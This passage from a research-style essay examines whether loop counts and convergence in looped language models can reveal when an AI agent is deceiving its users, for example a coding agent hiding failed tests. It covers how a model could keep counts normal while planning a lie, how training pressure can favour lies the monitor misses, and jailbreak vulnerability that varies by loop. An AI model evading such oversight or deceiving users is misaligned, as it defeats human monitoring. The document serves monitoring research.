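The argument that lying takes effort is reasonable, but the inference from effort to a higher loop count looks weak. Even a slowdown as large as the one in people would be hard to detect. In the studies that Verschuere and colleagues combined, people with no added burden took about 18% longer to lie than to tell the truth. If loops rose by the same proportion, a token that normally takes four loops would take 4.7 on average. That increase is about the same as the difference in loops between a space and a word in Logan's model.

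Extra loops seem most likely when a lie is new, has to fit several facts the user can check, and has to be told in one token with no written working. Suppose the user asks the coding agent which test file to review first. To hide the failure, the agent has to name a file that doesn't contain it but that the user would find a sensible place to start. This task resembles the puzzles in which Moosa and colleagues found that loop counts rose with the number of steps. The effect would also be easier to see in a model with a small loop, such as Huginn.

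When an agent answers with a plain "Yes", a normal loop count should barely reduce suspicion that it is lying. If, for example, 20% of lies and 10% of honest answers had a high count, a high count would double the odds that the answer was a lie. A normal count would lower those odds by only about 11%, because 80% of lies and 90% of honest answers would have one. If the agent had learned to say "Yes" by default, a high count could even be evidence that the answer was honest.

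## Testing the signal on known misconduct and setting an alarm

To test directly whether a model runs extra loops when it deceives someone, researchers could record its loop counts or halting probabilities and compare them with those from its honest answers. Arguments about effort can't settle the question, and no published study appears to have run this test.

The closest comparison is *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which cut models off at the end of a sentence in their written reasoning and made them answer at once. Deceptive answers first appeared later in the reasoning than honest ones and took longer to become stable. This resembles a later decision loop, but it was measured in sentences, and a model that takes more sentences to arrive at a lie does not necessarily run more loops on any single token.

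### A reward leak in a tiny looped model

Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, looked for misconduct inside the loop. The model had 2.3 million parameters, about 1,500 times fewer than Huginn. Fatima trained it by reinforcement learning on a deliberately flawed task, in which the input could contain a leak that let the model earn the reward without doing the task properly. Fatima then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal state at every loop.

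The results use a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen case of misconduct a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The probes scored 1.0 at every loop, but this does not show that loop monitoring works, because two controls that Fatima had registered in advance also scored 1.0. One control probed the model before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet had a chance to learn the exploit. The other probed only the input, before any loop had run. Even a single yes-or-no feature, recording whether the input contained the leak, scored 0.99.

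So the probes could succeed just by detecting the leak. In the coding-agent example, this would be like flagging every run whose log contains a failed test, whether or not the agent lied about it.

Fatima concludes that the loops added no information beyond the input, and that every study of this kind should include an input-only control. The conclusion covers one tiny model and one kind of exploit. The input alone also gave a perfect score, so the loops could not have improved on it. Fatima identifies three classes of exploit for which some loops should be more informative than others. A good test case would presumably use inputs that look the same whether or not the model misbehaves.

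### A detector that failed on look-alikes

A second warning comes from work on ordinary models. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They passed the states from eight layers to the output step and calculated the entropy of the next-token prediction at every position in the prompt. They then measured how often entropy fell from one token to the next in Llama and Qwen, and how often it rose in Gemma. They chose the direction for each model using separate data.

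Their main tests compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones. They then replaced the two harmless sets with a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful requests. One of these prompts asked how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model | Main harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
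| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the harmless prompts usually got the more suspicious score. The lowest AUROC was 0.090, for Llama on one of the harmful sets, which means a harmless look-alike outscored a harmful prompt 91% of the time. A team that had tested only on the main sets could have deployed an alarm that mostly flagged people who sent harmless prompts.

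Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal follows the structure of a prompt rather than its harmfulness, and they present it as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They left comparisons with simple baselines, such as prompt length and wording, to future work. These comparisons seem important because, in Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer they measured, close to the main result of 0.941 from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The model had done very little computation by that first layer, so much of the detector's success may come from the words themselves.

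They also didn't check whether the models complied with the harmful prompts, so their labels describe only what the user asked for. A monitor for deception needs labels that describe what the model did.

### Starting both runs from the same place

A better test would use honest and deceptive runs that begin identically. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five situations in which a model could gain by deceiving someone:

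- a card game where players announce the rank of cards they put face down
- a maze where a guide earns money for each instruction
- an investment adviser who earns the highest commission on the worst product
- a car seller who knows about hidden defects
- a job candidate who could invent a better offer from another employer

They never told the models to deceive. They labelled each run automatically from the facts of the situation, so a player who announced a queen but put down a seven was labelled deceptive. They ran each starting position many times, and when it produced both honest and deceptive runs, they kept one of each. They collected 100,000 runs from four ordinary reasoning models, and half of the runs were deceptive.

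A team could do the same with the coding agent. They could give it a log with one failed test and an incentive to finish quickly, run it 50 times, and keep pairs in which one run reports the failure and the other says everything passed.

Automatic labels can still be wrong. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that any move off the shortest path in the maze counted as deceptive, even if the model had misread the maze. These errors are worse than ordinary noise for a loop monitor, because confusion can raise the loop count too. One remedy is to show the model the same maze or log without any incentive to deceive, and drop the cases it still gets wrong.

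The team also has to decide which tokens to compare, since an average over the whole answer could hide the few that matter. To find the important part, Merrill and Srivastava kept the reasoning up to a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If including a sentence raised the deceptive share by more than 30 percentage points, they counted that sentence as a commitment to deceive. For example, a sentence would count if 10 of 50 continuations were deceptive before it and 30 of 50 after it, a rise of 40 points.

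These commitments came fairly late, on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. The proportion of deceptive runs with a clear commitment ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that internal signs of deception in agents were weak early in a task and clearer near the decision. It therefore makes sense to line up the runs at their decision points and to analyse separately those without a clear commitment.

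Loop signals raise a further difficulty because two runs that start identically have identical loop readings until their texts diverge. Up to that point, the model computes its states from the same tokens. (If the model starts its loops from noise, the runs must also share a random seed.) Suppose that at the crucial token the agent has a 70% chance of writing "Yes" and a 30% chance of writing "No". The system picks between them after the loops have finished, so the readings behind the lie and the honest answer are the same. The readings can differ only at later tokens, when the texts already differ.

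The team can work around this problem in two ways. It can check whether readings are higher at points in the reasoning where most continuations turn out deceptive than at points where few do. It can also compare false "Yes" answers about a log with a failure with its existing baseline of honest "Yes" answers about clean logs. This second comparison fixes the answer and varies the input, so it has different weaknesses from a comparison that fixes the input. A signal that appeared in both comparisons would be much more convincing than one that appeared in only one.

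### Matching the text, then trying to do without the loops

Deceptive answers often differ from truthful ones in length and wording. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which players question a truthful and a deceptive agent in Italian, the deceptive agent's answers averaged 70.7 words and the truthful agent's 75.1. The deceptive agent also hedged more and asked the player three times as many questions. Adding up the loops in each answer would give a total about 6% lower for the deceptive agent from length alone. Averaging the loops per token would remove the effect of length but not that of the extra hedges and questions, because different kinds of token take different numbers of loops.

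The team should therefore match answers for length and compare tokens of the same type. Difficulty is harder to match. In the earlier example, an agent hides a failure by steering the user to a different test file. For the honest version, the user could mention the failed test and ask for a different file that would be sensible to review. The agent then has to make the same search without hiding anything. If the loop count is just as high, the extra loops come from the search rather than the deception.

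Matching is never perfect, so the next step is to see how well a detector can do without the loops. The team should build at least three such detectors:

1. one that uses only the input, as in Fatima's control
2. one that reads the input and everything the agent wrote
3. one that uses the entropy and margin of the final prediction, which an ordinary model also provides

The loop signal is worth having only if adding it to these improves detection on new cases.

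The detector that reads the text has to be a good one, because comparison with a weak baseline can make the model's states seem to hold information that is available nowhere else. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from a looped model's states whether the model's eventual answer will be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens, but a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same text did about as well as the probe.

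This makes one of Merrill and Srivastava's results harder to interpret. They trained classifiers to predict commitments to deceive. In new situations, classifiers based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of at most 0.544, while classifiers based on internal states and attention reached up to 0.755. The gap is encouraging for internal monitoring in general, but counting words is a crude way to analyze text, and a fine-tuned language model might have closed some of the gap.

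### Deceptions the monitor hasn't seen

A monitor trained on lies about test results may only learn to recognise conversations about test results. Merrill and Srivastava guarded against this by training on four of their five situations and testing on the fifth, repeating this until each had been held out once. A team building a loop monitor should do the same, and choose its signal and threshold before it looks at the held-out cases.

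The test should hold out kinds of deception as well as settings. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and cites earlier benchmarks in which a detector's performance varied with the type of lie. For the coding agent, falsification would be saying that all the tests passed. Concealment would be mentioning only the tests that passed, and equivocation would be replying that "the results look good overall".

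False statements and omissions could affect a loop monitor quite differently. The monitor can examine the single token of a false "Yes", but an omission has no such token, and any extra work might be spread over the whole summary or come before it. A monitor that performed well on false statements and no better than chance on omissions could still be useful, but its operator would need to know about this limitation.

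The number of cases also affects how precisely these rates can be measured. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 deceptive runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If it flags 10 of 1,000 honest runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.5% to 1.8%, a difference of thousands of alarms at the scale of a commercial service. Tokens from the same run don't count as separate cases, because they share a prompt and a decision.

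### Changing the loop count

A signal could pass all of these tests and still be a by-product of something else. To find out whether deception depends on the extra loops, the team has to change the number of loops and see whether the deception changes.

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) uses forced loop counts to separate the question of whether a loop can do useful work at a given depth from whether a halting component can select the right depth. As in the Ouro experiment, forcing the count can show that a model needs four loops to deceive successfully, but not that it would run more loops when deceiving if it set the count itself.

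In their experiment with Ouro at four, six and eight loops, Wang and colleagues compared only questions on which the hint had helped at all three settings, so a change in the score could not come from a change in the set of questions. They did not test two loops because Ouro produced too many repetitive answers at that setting on some of the harder tasks.

The repetitive answers show why a test that lowers the loop count needs an honest control task. Running fewer loops might stop a deception just by making the model worse at everything. The matched task from earlier, in which the user openly asks for a different file, could serve as the control. Suppose that cutting the loops from four to three lowers the agent's success at hiding the failure from 60% to 30%. If its success on the honest task falls from 60% to 32%, the lost loop was helping with difficult choices in general. If honest success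 falls only to 58%, the lost loop mattered more for the deception.

Merrill and Srivastava made a finer intervention, on fewer than 10% of the attention heads in each model. They replaced these heads' activity at the deceptive sentence with activity from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. Replacing the activity of heads chosen using only the card game reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31–77% in the other four situations, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. They also substituted activity from unrelated deceptive runs, to check that the effect required honest activity.

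A team could adapt this by swapping the state after a particular loop. In a re-read loop such as Huginn's, later loops might undo the swap, as they undo added noise. So a swap that has no effect in such a model is only weak evidence that the loop didn't matter.

### The arithmetic of an alarm

Suppose a signal performs well enough for a team to build an alarm on it. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured detection or false-alarm rates for deception in a looped model.

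If tokens are independent, an alarm that goes off by mistake on 1 honest token in 1,000 would go off at least once in about 39% of honest 500-token answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and 86% of honest 2,000-token answers. To limit false alarms to 1% of honest 500-token answers, the team would need a per-token rate of about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, it would have to examine around 500,000 honest tokens to see ten false alarms.

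Readings on nearby tokens aren't independent, since an unfamiliar file name might cover several tokens that all have high readings. If false alarms came in groups of five, a rate of 1 in 1,000 tokens would affect only about 10% of 500-token answers instead of 39%. The team can avoid modelling this by setting the alarm per answer. It would take the highest reading in each honest answer and choose the threshold that only 1% of honest answers of similar length exceed.

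Even then, most alarms will be false if deception is rare. Imagine a million answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. The alarm catches 60% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

- 100 answers are deceptive, and the alarm catches 60 of them
- 999,900 answers are honest, and the alarm flags 9,999 of them

Only 60 of the 10,059 alarms are true, or about 1 in 168. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 838 hours and still miss 40 lies. The alarm has some use, since a flagged answer is about 60 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one, but a flag is far from enough to justify an accusation.

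The result depends heavily on how common deception is. The table keeps the same alarm and the same million answers.

| Deceptive answers | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 60,000 | 9,000 | 87% |

Another reason to be wary of test results is that researchers usually use equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs. In such a test, over 98% of this alarm's warnings would be true.

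Catching 60% of lies with 1% false alarms is also optimistic. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.97. With an AUROC of 0.755, the best Merrill and Srivastava achieved in unseen situations, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would catch only about 9% of lies. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still be useless for rare events. A team should report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate it plans to use.

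An alarm is more likely to be right if the team uses it only where deception is more likely, such as in reports on test runs that included a failure. But in those cases, a simple program that compares the report with the log would be easier to run and much more reliable. A loop alarm would be more useful where no such record exists, for instance when the agent explains why it chose one file over another, but there the team would also find it hardest to tell whether an alarm was right.

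A second, independent check would help more. Suppose a program reads the chain of thought behind each of the 10,059 alarms, catches half of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. That would leave about 30 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly a quarter would be true. However, the two checks together would catch only 30 of the 100 lies. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which would not hold for two signals from the same trajectory. All of these figures also assume that nobody is deliberately shifting the signal.

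### Sending a reviewer to the tokens that changed

A weaker use of the signal is triage. The software highlights tokens whose most likely candidate changed between loops and leaves a person to interpret them, rather than raising an alarm. One commenter in an online discussion, who had tried this with Ouro-2.6B, reported that the output was the same after every loop for at least 95% of tokens. That would leave at most 25 tokens to review in a 500-token answer.

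The measurements by Olszowiec and colleagues suggest a heavier load. The table gives the percentage of answer tokens whose leading candidate changed after the first loop.

| Model | Competition mathematics | School word problems | Simple sums | Harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 11% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 10% | 11% | 13% | 27% |
| LoopUS | 66% | 64% | 71% | 68% |
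| Huginn | 58% | 71% | 72% | 69% |

These Ouro runs used two extra loops, which gave each token more chances to change and may explain part of the difference from the commenter's figure. The figure also depends on the kind of text. On the mixed requests, a reviewer would see about 85 highlighted tokens in a 500-token answer from Ouro-2.6B and 135 in one from the Thinking version.

In Huginn, the method would highlight most of the text, so it would barely narrow the search. In LoopUS, the software could easily avoid this by ignoring the first loop, because almost all of the model's changes happen between the first loop and the second. It would then highlight only about 4% of tokens.

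A highlighted token can give the reviewer something specific to check. If "No" led after the first loop and "Yes" replaced it, the reviewer can open the test log and see which was right. The reviewer shouldn't treat the discarded "No" as a confession, since the later loops may have corrected a poor first guess. The commenter found that changes often affected only the phrasing, so it would help if the software left out changes between words with the same meaning.

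The more serious weakness is that a lie may not change between loops. If "Yes" led from the first loop, the software would not highlight it, and a reviewer who read only the highlighted tokens would miss the lie. Highlighting therefore seems better suited to examining answers already chosen for review than to choosing which answers to review.

Even that limited use needs a test. A team could give two groups of reviewers the same answers, some of them deceptive, and the same amount of time. One group would see the changed tokens highlighted, and the other would see an equal number of randomly chosen tokens of the same types highlighted. If both groups found the same number of lies, the loop signal would not have helped the reviewers.

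## How inputs, training and the model itself can move the signal

An alarm's false-alarm rate holds only while the signal behaves as it did when the team set the threshold. A user can send text that raises the loop count of an honest answer. Later training can lower every count, even when that training has nothing to do with deception. A model can also run loops that do nothing, which makes the count a poor measure of the computation behind a token.

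### Inputs that cancel the savings

The evidence on inputs comes mostly from early-exit networks, which can stop partway through their layers once an intermediate prediction looks good enough. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to slow such systems down or make them use more computation. In one study, small changes to the input wiped out up to 100% of the computation that adaptive networks had saved. Another study found slowdowns of up to fivefold in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, which are older language models used mainly to classify text.

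None of the early-exit studies in the survey mentions a looped language model, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. The loop limit would cap it. When Ouro-1.4B's gate stops it after 2.80 loops on average, forcing it to run to its limit of 4 every time would increase the average by 43%. A fivefold increase is possible only in a model that normally stops at a fifth of its limit or earlier.

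A modest increase could still overwhelm a monitor that relies on the count. The earlier example had 60 true alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million answers. Suppose that 5% of the honest answers now come from inputs that push the count to its limit, and that each of them sets off the alarm. The false alarms rise to about 59,500, so only 1 alarm in 1,000 is true, and checking them all takes almost 5,000 hours instead of 838. The team can't fix this by raising the threshold, because no count exceeds the limit, and honest answers that reach it have the same count as lies that do.

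Checking the quality of the answers would catch only some of these inputs. In one study, inputs that removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits also cut accuracy by 75–99%, but other methods of slowing the model leave its answers unchanged. An input may also slow the model unintentionally. Gu and colleagues describe work in which text designed only to make an early-exit version of BERT give wrong answers also slowed it down. If a burst of high counts comes from one user or one document, it makes sense to examine the input before suspecting the agent.

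If the system logs how many loops the hardware ran, other people's requests in the same batch can also change the recorded count. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) measured this effect. Tokens in the paper's best early-stopping models needed about three loops on average, but a batch of 32 sequences ran for 4.4 to 4.7 because it continued until its slowest token had stopped. In Ouro-2.6B, tokens could skip about 10% of their loops, while a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%. A monitor should therefore use the loop at which the stopping rule fired for the token itself.

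### What a compute penalty does to the count

Every loop costs money, so developers have a reason to train models to use fewer. Moosa and colleagues did this in their model design, which they call ANIRA, by minimising

L = L_CE + γ L_C

L_CE is the error in predicting the answer, measured for each token as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. L_C is the KL divergence, averaged over all tokens, between the model's probabilities of stopping at each loop and a distribution the researchers chose in advance. γ (gamma) sets the weight of L_C.

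The preset distribution makes each loop b times less likely than the one before. With b = 2 and a maximum of four loops, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. For this kind of distribution, the penalty on a token simplifies to

ln(b) × (expected stopping loop) − (entropy of the stopping chances) + a constant

When b = 2, each extra expected loop adds 0.69γ to the total loss, while the entropy term rewards the model for spreading its halting probability over several loops. If γ is 0.1 and the entropy term is ignored, an extra loop is worthwhile only if it cuts the prediction error by at least about 0.07.

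The "Yes" from the earlier worked example shows the effect on a single token. Its probability after each loop was 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.91. Suppose that "Yes" is the correct token in the training text and that these four predictions stay fixed. The stopping chances that minimise the total are then proportional to

(preset chance of loop t) × (probability of "Yes" after loop t)^(1/γ)

ANIRA's loop-by-loop version stops a token once its cumulative chance of stopping reaches 0.5, which gives these results:

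| γ | Expected stopping loop | Loop at which the token stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.60 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1 |

The preset distribution has an average of 1.73, so at γ = 10 the model has almost stopped responding to the token. A monitor would record a fall in the count from 4 to 1, even though the predictions at each loop did not change and nobody was trying to hide anything. In real training the predictions would also change, so the counts would not follow this table exactly.

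Moosa and colleagues applied the loop penalty to every token but counted prediction errors only on the answer. Training therefore favours an extra loop on a prompt token only if it helps the model write the answer later. If a coding agent's developers did the same, the penalty would be especially likely to lower the agent's loop counts while it reads a log.

Wu and colleagues measured how the strength of such a penalty affects loop counts, in models with up to eight loops and a preset average of about three. With a weak penalty, tokens went through more than six loops, even though they stopped as soon as their cumulative chance of stopping reached 5%. With a penalty ten times as strong, they went through about three, even though the threshold was higher, at 30%.

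Counts can still carry some information after this kind of training. Wu and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning their smallest model's loop counts among its tokens. Prediction error rose from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte, less than 1%. The original allocation, with more loops for tokens that needed them, therefore improved predictions only slightly.

The baseline can also shift during a single training run. In the first phase of ANIRA's training, the model learned the task and its loop counts rose, often almost to the maximum. In the second phase, the counts fell while the model kept its accuracy. A team that collected its baseline between the two phases would set its threshold far too high for the finished model.

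*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) shows how large such a shift can be. A small looped model could use up to 18 loops to solve hard Sudoku puzzles. It averaged 17.1 loops when trained without a penalty and 11.4 when trained with one that was introduced gradually. Both versions solved 57% of the puzzles.

### When the count stops varying

Training can also leave a model with almost no variation in its loop counts, a failure called halting collapse. When Sapunov applied the penalty at full strength from the start, the model averaged 3.7 loops and solved 3.8% of the puzzles, though this was a single run.

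Collapse was common even without a penalty. With the usual starting settings, nine of 13 runs got stuck at shallow depths and never learned the task. The gate began with a halting probability of about 0.5, so most tokens stopped after two loops. Training then provided little evidence that later loops were useful and little pressure to continue to them. Three of the nine lacked extra memory slots that the model needs for this task and would have failed anyway, but six of the other ten runs also failed. Starting the halting probability at about 0.05 fixed the problem in every run with 8 to 32 memory slots. Logan cites this history of collapse as the reason for training without a gate.

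Loop counts can also get stuck near the maximum. In the models that Wu and colleagues trained with one common method, the gates' expected stopping loop was between 3.6 and 3.8 out of eight, yet tokens ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops. A token stopped only when its cumulative probability of stopping reached 90%, so any token with more than 10% of that probability on the last loop ran all eight, however low its expected stopping loop.

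Lowering the threshold didn't solve this. Training had scored only a blend of the states from all eight loops, so the model never learned to predict from the single state left when a token stops. When Wu and colleagues made it predict from the last state alone, its error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the difference in error between their smallest and largest models.

A monitor may give no warning of either kind of collapse. If nearly every token runs eight loops, an alarm for unusual counts will rarely go off, and a team could mistake the lack of alarms for good behaviour. The team should therefore track how widely the counts vary as well as how many alarms it gets. The gate outputs in its log may still differ between tokens after the counts have become almost constant.

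### When a settled state means an idle loop

A monitor can avoid depending on the gate by measuring convergence depth, but early convergence doesn't always mean that the model finished early. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on Sudoku and other puzzles, supplying an extra copy of the puzzle before every update. Without that copy, training produced an identity solution, in which the loop passes its state on unchanged. The state settled at once, so every token would have looked easy by convergence depth. Yet this version solved only 29% of puzzles at the difficulty levels it had trained on and none at the next level up.

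A loop can also do real computation and still settle on a wrong answer. Another version of the model, which could not pass information along the rows, columns and boxes of the grid, solved no puzzles even though its states settled more strongly than those of any other version.

Stopping the model after each loop and measuring its prediction error on a sample of text makes it fairly easy to tell an idle loop from a finished one. In Logan's model the error fell from 3.80 after one loop to 3.20 after eight, then stayed level up to 32, so the state had settled after improving the prediction. In an identity solution, the error would be level from the first loop.

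A state can also grow without affecting the output, as it did in Lam-Muir's model. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained models with 44 and 129 million parameters to predict the next token after each of four loops. When the output step ignored the size of the state, the size grew to about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger one. When the output step took size into account, the state's size stayed between 44 and 77. The models with the large states could stop after one loop with less than a 1% rise in perplexity. A monitor of raw state change would record a lot of activity in these models, but a monitor of KL divergence would record very little.

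Sharma and Vu say the state grows because training cannot directly correct a quantity that has no effect on the prediction. The growth makes later loops less useful, because an update of a given size turns a large state less than a small one. An update of size 100 at right angles to a state of size 1,000 changes its direction by almost 6 degrees, while the same update to a state of size 50,000 changes it by about 0.1 degrees. Resetting each state to the size it had after the first loop barely affected the error.

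Even the definition of "settled" can reverse a result. Almost all of Huginn's tokens settled by the test that Olszowiec and colleagues used, which compares the size of late and early steps. Viakhirev and colleagues instead tested whether a small difference between two states shrinks by about 5% or more with each loop. In Huginn the difference stayed the same, so none of the 2,585 tokens they examined counted as settled.

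Ordinary training choices also affect convergence. Viakhirev and colleagues trained their model with a penalty on the size of the last update. Without the penalty, the model drifted instead of settling, and its accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. A developer would add or remove such a penalty to improve reasoning, and might not think to tell the people who run the monitor.

### A normal count from empty loops

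Moosa and colleagues also make an argument that limits what any loop count can prove. They argue that the version of ANIRA that decides after each loop can imitate any schedule chosen by the version that decides in advance:

1. Take any schedule, such as four loops for one token and two for another.
2. Let each loop pass the state on unchanged.
3. Let the gate stop each token at the scheduled loop.

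The counts then match the schedule exactly, even though the loops have computed nothing. The argument requires that the loop can learn to leave a state unchanged and that the gate is at least as capable as the component that sets the schedule.

If the state never changes, the gate's output stays the same, but the cumulative chance of stopping still rises with each loop. If a token stops once that chance passes 0.5, a gate that outputs 0.2 after every loop stops it at loop 4, and one that outputs 0.3 stops it at loop 2.

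A model could do other work in empty loops, such as those Ouro-1.4B may have after its top choice stops changing. If it used them to plan a deception, its loop count would still be normal.

The argument shows only that this is possible, and ANIRA's loop-by-loop decisions tended to follow the calculation. But in practice, a model may have many more loops than it needs to predict text well. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained to run three loops predicted text only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight.

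Developers can also train a model, on purpose or by accident, to alter the internal signals that a monitor reads.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct way to avoid counting empty loops as work is to check convergence alongside the gate. If a token ran four loops but its state and output stopped changing after the second, the count overstates the work. If the two empty loops later became active, changes in the state could reveal it even though the count stayed the same. The gate is still worth recording. Pagadala notes that Ouro's developers found their trained gate to be the best stopping rule at every computing budget on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although a rule based on changes in the state came within one or two points. Neither signal shows what the work was for, and a change in training can shift both at once.

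It also helps to keep the monitor's score out of training. If developers reward an agent for low scores, it can earn the reward either by lying less or by lying in ways that leave the signal normal. Choosing between versions of the agent can create the same pressure less obviously. If the developers have ten candidates and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may have picked the most honest version or the one whose lies the monitor is worst at detecting.

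A compute penalty creates a similar problem for a monitor based on loop counts, because it directly rewards low counts even if the developers never look at the monitor's score. A developer who wants to save compute and keep the count useful will have to compromise or base the monitor on something else.

Even a small update can shift the baseline, so a monitor needs recalibrating after every one. Viakhirev and colleagues trained a small adapter, an add-on that adjusts an existing model, to stop extra loops from spoiling Huginn's answers. The adapter pulled the states from later loops towards the state after eight loops. In 2,000 training steps, it raised accuracy at copying digits with 128 loops from zero to 100%. A monitor of convergence depth would then have needed a new baseline.

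Recalibrating the alarm on new honest runs after a model update restores only its false-alarm rate. The update could cut the share of lies the alarm catches from 60% to 30%, and a team that checked only honest answers would still see the usual 1% of false alarms. The team also has to repeat the tests on known misconduct, which takes much more work.

Gu and colleagues report that, in early-exit language models, cleaning up inputs that inflate the count, for example with a conversational model, worked better than training on examples of them. But a coding agent needs the exact contents of its log, and a cleaned-up copy might leave out a skipped test. It would be safer to let the agent work from the original and run the cleaned copy only for comparison. If the high count disappears, the original wording probably caused it, although the cleaning could also have removed whatever prompted the agent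 to lie.

### Rerunning an answer at another depth

A team can also rerun a flagged answer with a different number of loops. If "Yes" becomes "No", a reviewer has a good reason to open the log. The comparison is useful only if the model works properly at both depths. Logan trained one small model at exactly four loops and another at varying depths:

| Loops when tested | Error, trained at four loops | Error, trained at varying depths |
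|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.886 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.883 |

At a single loop, the first model's error was 6.01. Rerunning it at one loop would change many of its honest answers too.

Training at varying depths doesn't guarantee stable answers either. Viakhirev and colleagues gave Huginn simple problems that involved carrying a digit. It got 69% right at eight loops. At 32 or more, it got none right and gave the same wrong token every time, even though it had averaged 32 loops in training. Any test that changes the loop count, including a rerun, therefore needs an honest control.

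A model's safety behaviour can also depend on how many loops it runs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B at each of their four loops. The models gave fewer harmful responses to plain harmful requests at later loops, but later loops could be less safe against jailbreaks. Ouro-2.6B was most vulnerable to jailbreaks at loop 3, so a safety test that used only the final loop would have missed its weakest point.

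After standard safety training, many jailbreak attempts still produced harmful responses. The table gives the share that did, averaged over all the loops and attack methods in the study. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The last row gives the result for a method that Wang, Qi and colleagues designed to make several loops safe at once.

| Training | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
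|---|---|---|
| As released | 50% | 66% |
| Standard preference training | 21% | 45% |
| Training across several loops | 5% | 10% |

A rerun that produces a refusal instead of an answer, or the reverse, is therefore weak evidence that the original answer was deceptive, because the model may just behave differently at that depth. For the same reason, an operator who changes the stopping threshold to save money may also change how often the model complies with harmful requests. The operator should test safety at every loop where the stopping rule can end an answer, and repeat the tests whenever the rule changes.
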